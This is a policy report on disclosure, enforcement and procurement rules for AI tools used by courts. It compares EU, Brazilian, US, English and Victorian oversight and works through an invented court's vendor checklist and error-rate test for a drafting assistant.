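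Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers more decisions but requires less detail. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk tool, even if a human makes the final choice. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision.

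If a judge used a high-risk drafting tool, the court might reply that the tool proposed a draft, the judge revised it, and the judgment contains the reasons. The litigant would then know that the judge used AI, but not how often the tool misreads evidence. The request also goes to the deployer, which can explain only what the vendor has told it.

It is unclear whether people can use Article 86 yet. The start date of 2 August 2026 in the Act's original timetable still applies to provisions that legislators did not postpone, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) and A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 86 appears to be one of these provisions. But the right covers only high-risk tools, and the rules that define which court tools are high-risk apply only from December 2027. A public body could argue that nobody can use the right before then.

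### Idaho's ban on trade secret claims

A legislature can set rules on access to a tool's workings before anyone buys it. Idaho Code § 19-1910 requires everything the builder used to create or validate a pretrial risk tool to be open to public inspection, auditing and testing. Parties to a criminal case can review all the calculations and data behind the defendant's score, and the builder cannot use trade secrecy to block them. EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019) describes the law, in force since July 2019, as the first of its kind in the United States.

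As introduced, *House Bill 118* (2019) also required the state to validate each tool as free of bias before using it. In Law360's *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency*, the bill's sponsor recalls that the strongest opposition came when it became clear that nobody could show the tools were free of bias.

Idaho's approach is better than Wisconsin's warnings, because an expert can recalculate a score and challenge the weights. California's law instead makes agencies validate their pretrial tools, and Brazil bars judges from justifying decisions with predictions of reoffending. But Idaho's law covers only pretrial tools, so a defendant challenging a score at sentencing, as Loomis did, could not rely on it. A similar law for language models would be much harder to satisfy, since the vendor of a court tool seldom has the developer's training data.

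### What each form of access reveals

The most useful form of access depends on the kind of tool. The table compares a program that applies fixed rules (such as BOSCO), a formula that adds up weighted factors, and a language model.

| Form of access | Rule-based program | Scoring formula | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Whether the rules match the law | The factors and usually their weights, but not the accuracy of the predictions | Little about the model's behaviour |
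| Test access | Mistakes in the cases someone thinks to try | How each answer changes the score | Error rates, and differences when only a name changes |
| Expert review under a confidentiality order | The code, plus known bugs and past changes | How the developer chose the weights, and results by group | System prompts, test reports, known failures and model versions |
| Explanation of one result | Which rule excluded the applicant | Which answers raised the score, and what would have lowered it | Which sources the tool retrieved, but no reliable account of its reasoning |

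Test access to a program like BOSCO would let Civio enter the details of a widow who qualifies and see whether the program refuses her. But this finds only the mistakes that testers suspect. With the code, an expert can compare every rule with the law, including rules that nobody has complained about.

Test access can reveal almost everything about a simple formula. If a score is a weighted sum of 21 answers, 22 test runs are enough to recover all the weights: one baseline run, then 21 runs that each change a different answer. Rounding the score to a scale of one to ten makes this slower but not impossible. A vendor that wants to keep such a formula secret will therefore resist unlimited testing almost as strongly as disclosure.

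For a language model, test access is usually the most informative kind of access. The tester must use the version that the court used, and should run each case several times because the output can vary. By the time of an appeal, the developer may have retired that version, and an expert would then have to rely on saved outputs, usage logs and old test reports.

A drawback of a confidentiality order is that the defendant and the public may not see the evidence the expert sees. If the expert finds a fault that affects other people, the order should let the court warn them.

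### The vendors' case for secrecy

Vendors can lose money if competitors see their work. A scoring formula may take years of data collection to develop, and a rival could copy its weights in minutes. This is a good argument against publication but a weaker one against disclosure to the defence under a protective order, since the defence does not compete with the vendor. Some risk remains because a defence expert who sees the formula may later work for a competitor.

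The Dutch government's concern about people adapting their behaviour is persuasive only when they can easily change what the tool measures. Someone who knows that a sudden rise in a bank balance triggers a fraud check can spread the money over several accounts. But a defendant who learns how much a tool counts past arrests cannot undo those arrests. And if a formula gives credit for finding a job, the state should welcome people finding jobs in response.

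A more practical objection is the cost of repeated reviews, because a small vendor cannot support a separate examination of its code in every criminal case. New Jersey filters out some requests by requiring defendants to show a particular need, and courts could also let later defendants use an earlier expert's report on the same version of the tool.

Vendors may also withdraw a tool that they cannot protect, and judges would then decide without it. The Wisconsin court worried that many criminal justice decisions rest on intuition, which nobody can inspect either. But that concern is a reason to prefer a tool that can be checked, and a court can make openness a condition of the purchase.

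### When the agency has nothing to disclose

Public records requests are cheaper than lawsuits, but they have produced little information about how such tools work. For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), the law professors Brauneis and Goodman filed 42 requests in 23 American states about six predictive programs. They asked for enough information to understand each program's policy choices and judge its usefulness and fairness, but in almost every case they did not get it. Only Allegheny County in Pennsylvania supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail about how it was developed.

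Vendors' contracts limited access in two ways. Some courts that used a pretrial score from the Arnold Foundation, a non-profit, replied that their agreements with it barred disclosure. More often, the agency had nothing to release because it had never required its supplier to hand over the relevant records. Brauneis and Goodman concluded that excessive trade secret claims were a problem, but not the biggest one.

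Nobody seems to have repeated the 42 requests. The closest later work, *Is It Just Dumb Luck?* (2024), reviews public records laws and court rulings across the United States on technologies such as licence plate readers and gunshot detectors. It finds that officials regularly rely on exemptions, even in states that define public records broadly.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* proposes that governments consider a vendor's commitment to openness alongside its price, and make data sharing a condition of the contract. A court could use the same approach to secure the right to release test reports and validation studies, not just see them. The vendor could mark specific passages, such as a confidential formula, as secret and give its reasons, so that the court could still release the rest.

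## Who enforces the rules against courts and public bodies

A duty to disclose has little effect unless someone can notice a breach, investigate it and order a correction. Regulators routinely inspect companies, so enforcing the rules against vendors is fairly ordinary. Enforcing them against courts is harder, because an official who can inspect a judge's tools may also gain influence over the judge.

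Suppose a vendor tells courts that 1% of the citations in its tool's drafts do not support the text, when the true figure is 6%, and a court starts using the tool without first assessing its impact. The consequences depend on the country.

### The European authority and its limits

From December 2027, the vendor and the court in this example would both breach the EU's AI Act. A litigant or lawyer who was suspicious of the error rate could complain to the national *market surveillance authority*, which checks that AI products comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Article 74* requires each state to give this job, for court tools, to its data protection authority or to another body that meets the same legal conditions. The body must be independent, so a justice ministry could not do the job.

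The authority has strong powers over the vendor. It can demand the tool's training and test data sets and all the documentation. It can see the source code only if it needs to do so to check compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. In the example, the test reports would probably show how the vendor arrived at 1%. The authority could then order a correction or take the product off the market.

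The authority's powers over the court are less certain. Article 74(8) provides that market surveillance "shall in no way affect the independence of judicial authorities" or interfere with their activities when they act in their judicial capacity. The article does not define where judicial capacity begins. The authority can probably check whether the court carried out an impact assessment, because the assessment concerns the tool and not a particular case. It clearly could not read a judge's prompts in a pending case. Usage logs are a harder case because the authority may need them to count bad drafts, but they also show what each judge asked. The authority could request monthly totals instead.

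Withdrawing a product from the market would take it away from judges in the middle of cases, and a court might call that interference. The argument seems weak, because such an order applies to every customer and judges can decide cases without the tool. The Court of Justice of the European Union will probably have to settle the point. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees AI in EU institutions, except in the Court of Justice when it acts judicially.

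### Why the AI Office does not supervise court tools

The EU's central AI Office supervises AI systems whose vendor also developed the underlying model. The EU's Digital Omnibus makes an exception for tools used in the administration of justice, so if OpenAI sold its own drafting assistant to French courts, a French authority would supervise it. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, reads the exception the same way in its guide *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. National authorities would supervise a product like Learned Hand even without the exception, because it runs on other companies' models.

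The exception prevents an office of the European Commission from supervising the AI tools national judges use, but up to 27 authorities may have to examine the same product, and some will have few AI specialists. The Commission also remains solely responsible for general-purpose models, so a national authority that traced the bad citations to the model would need the Commission's help. The AI Office must publish its decisions, including the companies' names and any penalties, but the Omnibus adds no such duty for national authorities. A Spanish court might therefore never learn that the Portuguese authority had found a fault in a tool the court uses.

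### Fines, and the authorities that do not exist yet

Article 99(8), in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, lets each EU country decide how far its authorities can fine public bodies. One country could fine a court that skipped its impact assessment, while another could exempt all its courts. Exempting them would not be a great loss, because a fine on a court mostly moves public money from one budget to another, and the court may have to cut services to pay it. The Omnibus expressly lets countries use warnings and other non-monetary measures. An order to complete the missing assessment by a fixed date would help litigants more than a fine.

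A bigger problem is that many countries have been slow to name an authority. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reported that most were behind schedule a week before the 2 August 2025 deadline. As of 17 June 2026, nine countries had named both required authorities, one for market surveillance and one to oversee the bodies that certify AI systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Another 12 had made partial progress, and six had named neither. This seems to be the latest full count, so the number may have risen by December.

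The delay also affects equality bodies and others that protect fundamental rights. The Act lets them obtain documents about a tool, but since the Omnibus they must request them from the market surveillance authority. Where no such authority exists, they have only the powers that other laws give them.

### Brazil's committee

In Brazil, a court could have bought the tool in the example only for low-risk uses. If the bad citations indicated a rights violation, a lawyer could ask the bar association to petition the national AI committee. The court would have to report the errors as an incident if they disrupted its services.

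The resolution of the National Council of Justice allows the committee to order an audit or impact assessment of a tool and set a deadline for correcting a breach. Courts need the committee's permission before they use high-risk facial recognition. Its strongest power is probably reclassification, since moving a commercial language model into the high-risk class effectively bans it for that use.

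The committee has much less power over people and courts. Article 40 describes its monitoring as "without a disciplinary nature", and the committee can only refer breaches to the competent authority. The council's plenary can also change the committee's decisions.

The committee has 14 full members. Those from the council, the courts, the judges' associations and the judicial schools can vote, while outsiders from the bar, the prosecution service, the public defenders and civil society can only speak. If each group divides its seats evenly between full members and alternates, ten full members have a vote and four do not. There is a reasonable argument for denying lawyers and prosecutors a vote, since they appear before the judges whose tools they would be voting on. That argument is less convincing for civil society, whose members need not have cases before the courts.

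Reports on private chatbot subscriptions go to the committee through the local oversight offices and also stay inside the judiciary. A judge who reports nothing is unlikely to be noticed until a fabricated citation appears in a judgment.

Diogenes, Ferraz and Trindade argue in *Perspectivas éticas* that the resolution's binding force is weaker because it refers to "necessary corrective measures" instead of setting explicit sanctions. But judges can still face consequences. The paper describes an investigation by the National Council of Justice into a judge in Montes Claros who used ChatGPT to write a judgment. The judgment denied compensation to a public servant and relied on eight cases that the claimant's lawyer found did not exist. The gap is clearer for courts as institutions, since the resolution sets no penalty for a court that never registers its tool.

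The resolution took effect in July 2025, and courts had until March 2026 to make existing projects comply. It is unclear whether the committee has published its first annual report. Without that report, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the committee has ordered an audit or reclassified a tool.

### American and English oversight

An American immigration court that used the tool in the example would answer to the executive branch. The Justice Department's own chief AI officer could waive the requirement to assess the tool. Inspectors general, who audit individual agencies, and the Government Accountability Office can investigate, publish their findings and recommend changes, but they cannot order an agency to make those changes.

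The federal judiciary supervises itself. A litigant could appeal a judgment with bad citations or complain about the judge's conduct to other federal judges, but neither route is designed to establish how often an AI tool is wrong.

Congress can hold hearings, control the courts' budget and pass laws, but most of its influence in this area has been informal. Two judges publicly explained their withdrawn rulings only after a senator wrote to them. Such a letter can get answers quickly, but politicians write one only when an error is embarrassing enough to get their attention.

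In England and Wales, senior judges decide which tools judges may use, with advice from a group drawn from different courts. The Ministry of Justice's courts service provides much of the technology. Parliament can question ministers about that service, as it did over missing register entries, but it does not supervise how a judge uses AI in a case. A litigant who suspected the 6% error rate would have to persuade the organisations that chose the tool to examine it.

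### What Victoria's law reform commission proposes

Courts in the Australian state of Victoria also supervise themselves, and the Victorian Law Reform Commission found the arrangements patchy. Most courts have their own committee or working group. Court Services Victoria, which supplies their technology, has an AI working group of 17 people, mainly from IT and business transformation. The commission describes this group as junior, with limited power to make decisions. An earlier committee of judges and outside experts under the Chief Justice closed in April 2024 for lack of money.

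The commission's 2026 proposals would create a technology committee under the Courts Council, the governing body that the Chief Justice chairs. The head of each court would appoint a judge to lead its work on AI, with time set aside for the job. Court Services Victoria would publish a yearly inventory of all AI tools, including transcription and legal research software. It would also write an *assurance framework*, a structured set of questions for rating a tool's risks before a court buys it and while the court uses it.

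With these reforms, a Victorian litigant could search the inventory and find the tool from the example, and the committee could examine the tool's error rate. But the committee would only advise the Courts Council, and the head of each court would decide whether to act on the council's recommendations.

The commission decided against a list of banned or high-risk uses, mainly because the list would soon be out of date. It also thought that letting each court set its own tolerance for risk was less likely to infringe judicial independence. Representatives of the Judicial College of Victoria found even a legal duty to consult court users "worrying", though they accepted a moral obligation to do so. This concern seems overstated, because a court can consult users before buying software without constraining how judges decide cases.

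### Outside inspection and judicial independence

Judges have good reasons to be wary of outside inspectors. An inspector could see prompts that reveal a judge's leanings. An inspector could also put pressure on an unpopular court, without mentioning a case, by investigating its tools more often than other courts' tools. Europe requires an independent authority, which reduces this risk, but governments still have some influence over such bodies through budgets and appointments.

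Self-supervision creates a conflict of interest. A court that finds a serious fault in its drafting tool may have to reopen cases and admit that its judges missed the errors, so it has a reason not to look for faults. Appeals do not solve this, because an appeal court reviews one judgment at a time and a 6% error rate can be seen only across many. The Australian legal scholar Gabrielle Appleby, quoted by the commission, warns that the trust people once placed in exclusive judicial self-regulation "no longer exists, or at least, is no longer sufficient".

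| Place | Who supervises court tools | Can it stop the use of a tool? | Role for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, from December 2027 | An independent national authority | Yes, by acting against the vendor | The authority is itself outside the courts |
| Brazil | A committee of the National Council of Justice | Yes, for commercial language models, by reclassifying them | The bar, prosecutors, defenders and civil society speak but cannot vote |
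| US federal courts | The judiciary | Courts make their own decisions | Congress, mostly informally |
| England and Wales | Senior judges | Yes, by refusing approval | Parliament can question the courts service |
| Victoria, as proposed | A committee under the Courts Council | No, the head of each court decides | Consultation with court users, and experts when needed |

In Canada, the Chief Justice and the justice minister jointly chair a committee on modernising courts, which gives both the judiciary and the executive a say. The committee publishes its terms of reference and writes guidance, but it does not carry out inspections.

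An outside inspector can carry out most of the inspection without seeing a judge's deliberations. It can test the product on closed cases, compare the results with the vendor's figures and confirm that the court completed its paperwork. Only the logs of live cases reveal deliberations, and a body within the judiciary could analyse those and give the inspector the totals. EU data protection law already divides supervision in a similar way. It bars data protection authorities from supervising how courts handle personal data in their judicial role, and suggests that bodies within the justice system do so instead.

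The European rules come closest to this division, as long as the authorities have enough staff and do not treat every question about a court's software as off limits. Brazil could get much of the same benefit by letting the bar or the public defenders trigger an audit of a product unless the committee publishes its reasons for refusing. Victoria's auditor-general, who has already examined how Court Services Victoria is organised, could compare the proposed inventory with the courts' software invoices without needing to see any prompts.

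## What to demand before deployment, worked through for one court

A court is most likely to get information about an AI tool before it signs the contract, while the vendor still wants the sale. The following example and its figures are invented. A reseller offers a trial court with 30 judges and 12 research attorneys an assistant that researches the law and drafts rulings. The assistant runs on another company's language model, to which the reseller has added a case-law search and its own system prompt. The reseller advertises 96% accuracy. The court wants to use the tool on civil motions, and in about a fifth of them at least one side has no lawyer.

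### What the published guides recommend

The court can start from existing lists. The National Center for State Courts' *AI Readiness for the State Courts* (2025) has a 15-item licensing checklist in its section on vendors. Open Contracting Partnership's *Buying AI* (2026) is a much shorter handout for public agencies. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American public agencies, publishes the *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, a form that vendors fill in themselves.

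The first two guides cover the same main topics, including data ownership, vendor updates, bias and human oversight, but differ on what counts as good evidence. Open Contracting Partnership tells agencies to ask for real-world data instead of benchmarks from controlled environments, and to see the tool working in a similar agency. The National Center for State Courts accepts references, case studies and pilot results, but also wants testing before deployment. A court needs both kinds of evidence, because another court can report whether its staff still use the tool after a year, but only a controlled test shows how many errors staff missed.

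The FactSheet is a useful first request because a vendor may already have completed one. In it, the vendor lists each function separately and describes the configuration options and default settings. The coalition may publish the completed forms.

The National Center's checklist leaves each court to define success, so it sets no maximum error rate. It also lacks an item for a public summary. The center considers it a reason to buy a product if the court can avoid a formal request for proposals. Skipping that request saves time, but the court loses the stage at which several vendors compete to answer its questions.

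### The file

The court should have ten documents before it first uses the tool. "Stop" in the table means the court does not sign the contract, or does not start using the tool, until the problem is fixed.

| Document | Question it answers | Who can supply it | Adequate if it contains | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended and excluded uses | What may staff use the tool for? | Reseller proposes, court decides | Each permitted task and type of case, and a list of exclusions | The reseller's terms exclude the use it is selling |
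| Model and version | What exactly is the court buying? | Reseller, from the developer | Product version, model name and version, any retirement date | The reseller won't name the model |
| Accuracy on comparable work | How often is it wrong on cases like ours? | Reseller, or another court that uses it | Error rate per draft, test date, type of case, definition of an error | The reseller won't explain its figure |
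| Known failure conditions | When should staff distrust it? | Developer, reseller and other customers | Specific examples, including errors that customers reported | The reseller claims there are none |
| Performance by group or language | Does it work worse for some people? | Reseller in part, otherwise the court's own test | Separate error rates for the main groups and languages the court serves | The court finds a serious gap and can't exclude the affected cases |
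| Data handling | Who can see case files and drafts? | Reseller, developer and hosting company | Every company that receives data, what it keeps and for how long | Any of them may train models on court files |
| Reseller's changes | What did the reseller add to the model? | Reseller | Prompts, search system, filters and further training, at least in outline | The reseller can't describe its own changes |
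| Local test report | Does it work on our cases? | The court, alone or with others | Version tested, limits set in advance, results by type of case | The error rate is over the limit, or the reseller forbids testing |
| Usage logs | Could we find the affected cases later? | Reseller or hosting company | A sample export with user, time, version, sources and output | The court can't get a copy |
| Public summary | What should people in these cases know? | The court | One page on purpose, limits, error rate and human checks | The contract forbids publishing error rates |

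No single company can supply the whole file. Where the law gives the court some of these documents, as it will for high-risk tools in the EU, the court can start with those.

### How the reseller's answers measure up

The brochure advertises help with every kind of case, so the court writes its own list of uses. The National Center for State Courts advises courts to specify permitted uses and prohibit adjudicative functions. A drafting tool comes close to adjudicating, because a draft ruling has to state who wins. The court therefore lets the tool draft rulings only after the judge has decided the outcome, and only on civil motions.

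Written exclusions matter because vendors have an incentive to propose further uses. According to LAist, the founder of Learned Hand suggested that the Riverside court start with one common civil motion and "then expand quickly once we earn our stripes". The Los Angeles contract already covers motions to suppress evidence and requests for relief after a conviction, which the county's district attorney called his greatest concern. In the constructed case, any new use requires a new local test.

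The reseller's 96% is the share of citations that lead to a real case. The reseller has never measured how many drafts contain a serious error. Real vendors' figures can be just as hard to interpret. After researchers in 2024 found hallucinations in a third of answers from Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI tool, the company published its own error rate for the first time, putting it at 10%. *There is no free benchmark*, by Guha, Zhang and colleagues, suggests that the two tests may have used different kinds of questions, but outsiders can't check without knowing how Thomson Reuters built its test. The paper also describes how another vendor, Paxton AI, advertised accuracy above 94% on a test so easy that simple word-counting programs get almost everything right.

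When the court asks about known failures, the reseller replies that there are none. This is a reason to stop, since every language model makes mistakes. The court then asks for complaints from other customers, and the reseller sends 14 support tickets, five of which concern handwritten exhibits.

The data-handling document takes the longest because the reseller has to ask its own suppliers. The National Center for State Courts recommends that vendors disclose every linked third party and investor, including those involved in development and hosting. It lists as a warning sign a vendor that claims to comply with the rules but does not mention that an offshore partner with unclear data practices built a key component.

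The court then tests the tool on 300 closed motions. It has decided in advance to accept serious errors in at most 3% of drafts.

| Type of case | Drafts | Drafts with a serious error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides have lawyers | 240 | 4 | 1.7% |
| At least one side has no lawyer | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| All | 300 | 10 | 3.3% |

If the tool worked equally well on both types of case, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for cases without lawyers on both sides runs from roughly 4% to 21%. Even the lowest plausible rate is above the court's limit, so the court excludes those cases. For cases where both sides have lawyers, the true rate could still be about 4%, so the court approves a pilot instead of general use.

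If the court had used only the average, it would have rejected a tool that may work well on most of its motions. With a limit of 4%, it would have accepted the tool for everyone, including the people least able to spot a mistake. Guha and colleagues cite a similar problem in medicine, where a model that detected collapsed lungs on X-rays did noticeably worse on untreated patients, whose condition was the most dangerous.

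The public summary can now be short and specific:

"The court is testing an AI tool that finds cases and writes first drafts of rulings on civil motions. The judge decides the motion before the tool writes a draft, and checks the draft afterwards. In a test on 240 closed cases, four drafts had a serious error. The court does not use the tool if either side has no lawyer, because the tool made more errors in those cases."

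### A smaller file for transcription, a larger one for scores

Transcription needs much less paperwork. The National Center for State Courts lists it among the general tasks for which courts can usually buy an existing product. The court can ask for the version, the data-handling document, accuracy figures by language and accent, and a short local test. For the test, staff might compare transcripts of 20 hearings with the recordings and count only errors that change the meaning, such as a wrong date.

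A smaller file is acceptable because a judge or party who doubts a passage can listen to the recording. A court that cannot keep the audio should not buy the tool. If the product also summarises hearings, that feature needs the full file, because checking a summary for omissions means going through the whole hearing.

A court needs more than the ten documents to assess a tool that scores people. The National Center lists tools that sort cases by risk among the specialist tools that courts may do better to build themselves, because they depend on local data. If a court buys one, a single accuracy figure can mislead it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 released defendants will miss their court date, and a tool flags 80 of them along with 180 of the 900 who will appear. The vendor can truthfully report that the tool classified 80% of defendants correctly, although 69% of the people it flagged would have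 come to court.

The file for a scoring tool should therefore give these four counts for each major group, not just a percentage. It should also include:

- every factor in the score and its weight
- a way for people to see and correct the data about them
- a review by someone independent of both the vendor and the court
- a rule, written in advance, for withdrawing the tool.

For probation services, McClory-Tiarks (2026) supports a framework that requires an assessment before adoption and allows withdrawal if harm emerges. The court should refuse to buy a tool if the vendor won't let a defendant's expert examine the formula.

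Few trial courts could do all of this alone. British police forces have a similar problem, and JUSTICE's *New standards body needed to stop ‘AI wild west’ in policing* proposes an independent central body that would set mandatory standards and help forces test tools against them. The same arrangement would suit courts that buy scoring tools.

### Whether a small court can do this

The main objection to such a file is that small courts lack the staff to compile it. In Thomson Reuters' *U.S State Courts are cautious about GenAI* (2025), 68% of courts reported staff shortages and 48% of court professionals said they did not have enough time for their work. Testing can also take far longer than planned. Alaska's court system expected its self-help chatbot to take three months, but refining and evaluating it took more than a year, according to Thomson Reuters.

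In the hypothetical case, two attorneys grade every draft, which takes 200 hours and costs $16,000 at $80 an hour. That cost would be about 5% of the Los Angeles contract with Learned Hand, but more than Riverside's entire agreement with the company, which LAist puts at $10,000. Twelve attorneys could share the work at about 17 hours each, but in a court with only two, each would spend 100 hours on it.

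Small courts could avoid this by relying on other courts' results, but few are available. The Nuffield Foundation's *Artificial intelligence & justice* (2026) mapped 45 AI and data-driven tools in use or development in British civil, family and administrative justice. Only seven had a publicly available evaluation, according to the foundation's summary, *AI rollout in UK justice system is outpacing scrutiny, new report warns*. Courts will have to produce most of the evidence together.

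Courts are better placed than law firms to share test results. Guha and colleagues explain that firms have a strong incentive to keep their results secret because they compete for clients. Courts don't have these competitors, and they also hold closed cases that a vendor has not seen. Testing on those cases makes it harder for the vendor to tune its product to the test.

The paper describes three ways to organise shared testing, depending on the budget. The most expensive is a permanent programme, like the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's testing of facial recognition since 1994. The cheapest is a grant to researchers for one narrow test. The middle option is a consortium in which a public body chooses the tasks, academics design the test, and users provide money and lawyers to grade the output. A group of trial courts could probably manage a consortium.

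Shared tests aren't enough on their own, because the correct answer to a question about eviction can differ between counties. Courts could share a set of cases for testing research skills and citations, and each could add a few dozen of its own files.

Some of the infrastructure for sharing already exists. The National Center for State Courts runs an AI Sandbox where judges and staff can try tools, and it vets candidates with a questionnaire described in its *Due diligence survey*. It developed the questionnaire with the Thomson Reuters Institute, which is part of a vendor, so a court should add its own questions. The Judicial Artificial Intelligence Consortium has 325 members and excludes vendors, according to Law360's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption*. Its judges meet online about once a quarter to exchange questions and advice. Neither organization seems to publish error rates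 yet.

### Buying in stages

A court can also spread out the work by buying a small trial first. New Jersey's courts began with 11 users of an internal AI tool in early 2025 and now have more than 2,000, Law360 reports. Orange County's court in California first tested its staff chatbot, EVA, with a small group and questions about civil procedure. Staff rated the answers, and experts used the ratings to correct the underlying material. Testing also showed that many of the court's written procedures were outdated or inconsistent.

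A trial can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Riverside gave seven attorneys access to Learned Hand without setting criteria for expansion. The court is sensibly cautious about how the tool is used, and the attorneys do not draft tentative rulings with it. But a court without criteria can easily mistake enthusiasm for the tool for evidence that the trial succeeded.

In this hypothetical case, the pilot gives three attorneys access for three months and then ends automatically. To keep using the tool, the court needs a complete file and a second test with an acceptable error rate. The court also fixes the full price in advance. The Open Contracting Partnership recommends asking any vendor that offers a free pilot about its usual fees, because a court that has rearranged its work around a tool is in a poor position to bargain.

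### When the vendor refuses

San José's privacy staff found vendors hesitant to provide information about privacy and data use, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. The city contacted other agencies with the same problem, and about 50 joined the first meeting, in November 2023, of what became the GovAI Coalition. The coalition published its FactSheet in March 2024, and slides from the coalition show that some vendors completed it, including BuildCheck AI and Citibot. The coalition also planned a registry where agencies could read the completed forms and each other's experiences with a product.

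This shows that joint demands can work with some vendors, but not that the largest ones will comply. Ho and Martin recommend that courts buy collectively, but warn that even a contract for the whole federal judiciary may be small compared with that of a mid-sized company with engineers. The coalition also has modest funds. Macasero reported in the Mercury News that San José began turning it into an independent non-profit in April 2026 with a $150,000 grant.

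Nobody seems to have counted how often vendors abandon a sale because a court asks for documents. They may more often just not answer. techUK, the British technology industry's trade body, acknowledges that questions about liability, transparency, model changes and data ownership go unanswered every day in conversations with vendors.

If the reseller won't reveal the exact wording of its system prompt, the court can accept a confidential description and rely on its own test. But the court should end the purchase if the reseller won't name the model or allow testing, because it would have no way to know what it is buying or whether it works.

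A court that rejects a vendor's terms may lose less than it fears, because a specialist product is not always better than a general one. Ho and Martin asked Westlaw's AI survey tool and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to compare open-meetings laws in ten states. Claude made mistakes, but its answer was substantially more accurate and complete for at least seven of the states. For Pennsylvania, Westlaw's tool analysed a law on municipal pensions instead, and it gave no answer for Tennessee. Ten states are too few to rank the products, but a court could run a similar comparison in an afternoon before it accepts a vendor's terms.

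A small court shouldn't build its own tool to replace the vendor's. The National Center for State Courts strongly advises courts against building their own generative AI and suggests buying a model and hosting it securely. New Jersey's judiciary did something similar statewide, running a tool based on a public model inside its own systems. A court can also keep working as it does now. JUSTICE found that AI for summarising and drafting had not made work more efficient in British policing, so a court can't assume it is giving up large savings.

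A court with two research attorneys, no partners and no statewide tool can still ask for the model version and a list of excluded uses, and it can test the tool on 30 of its own closed cases. A clean result from such a small test could justify using the tool to find precedents that an attorney then reads, but not to draft rulings.
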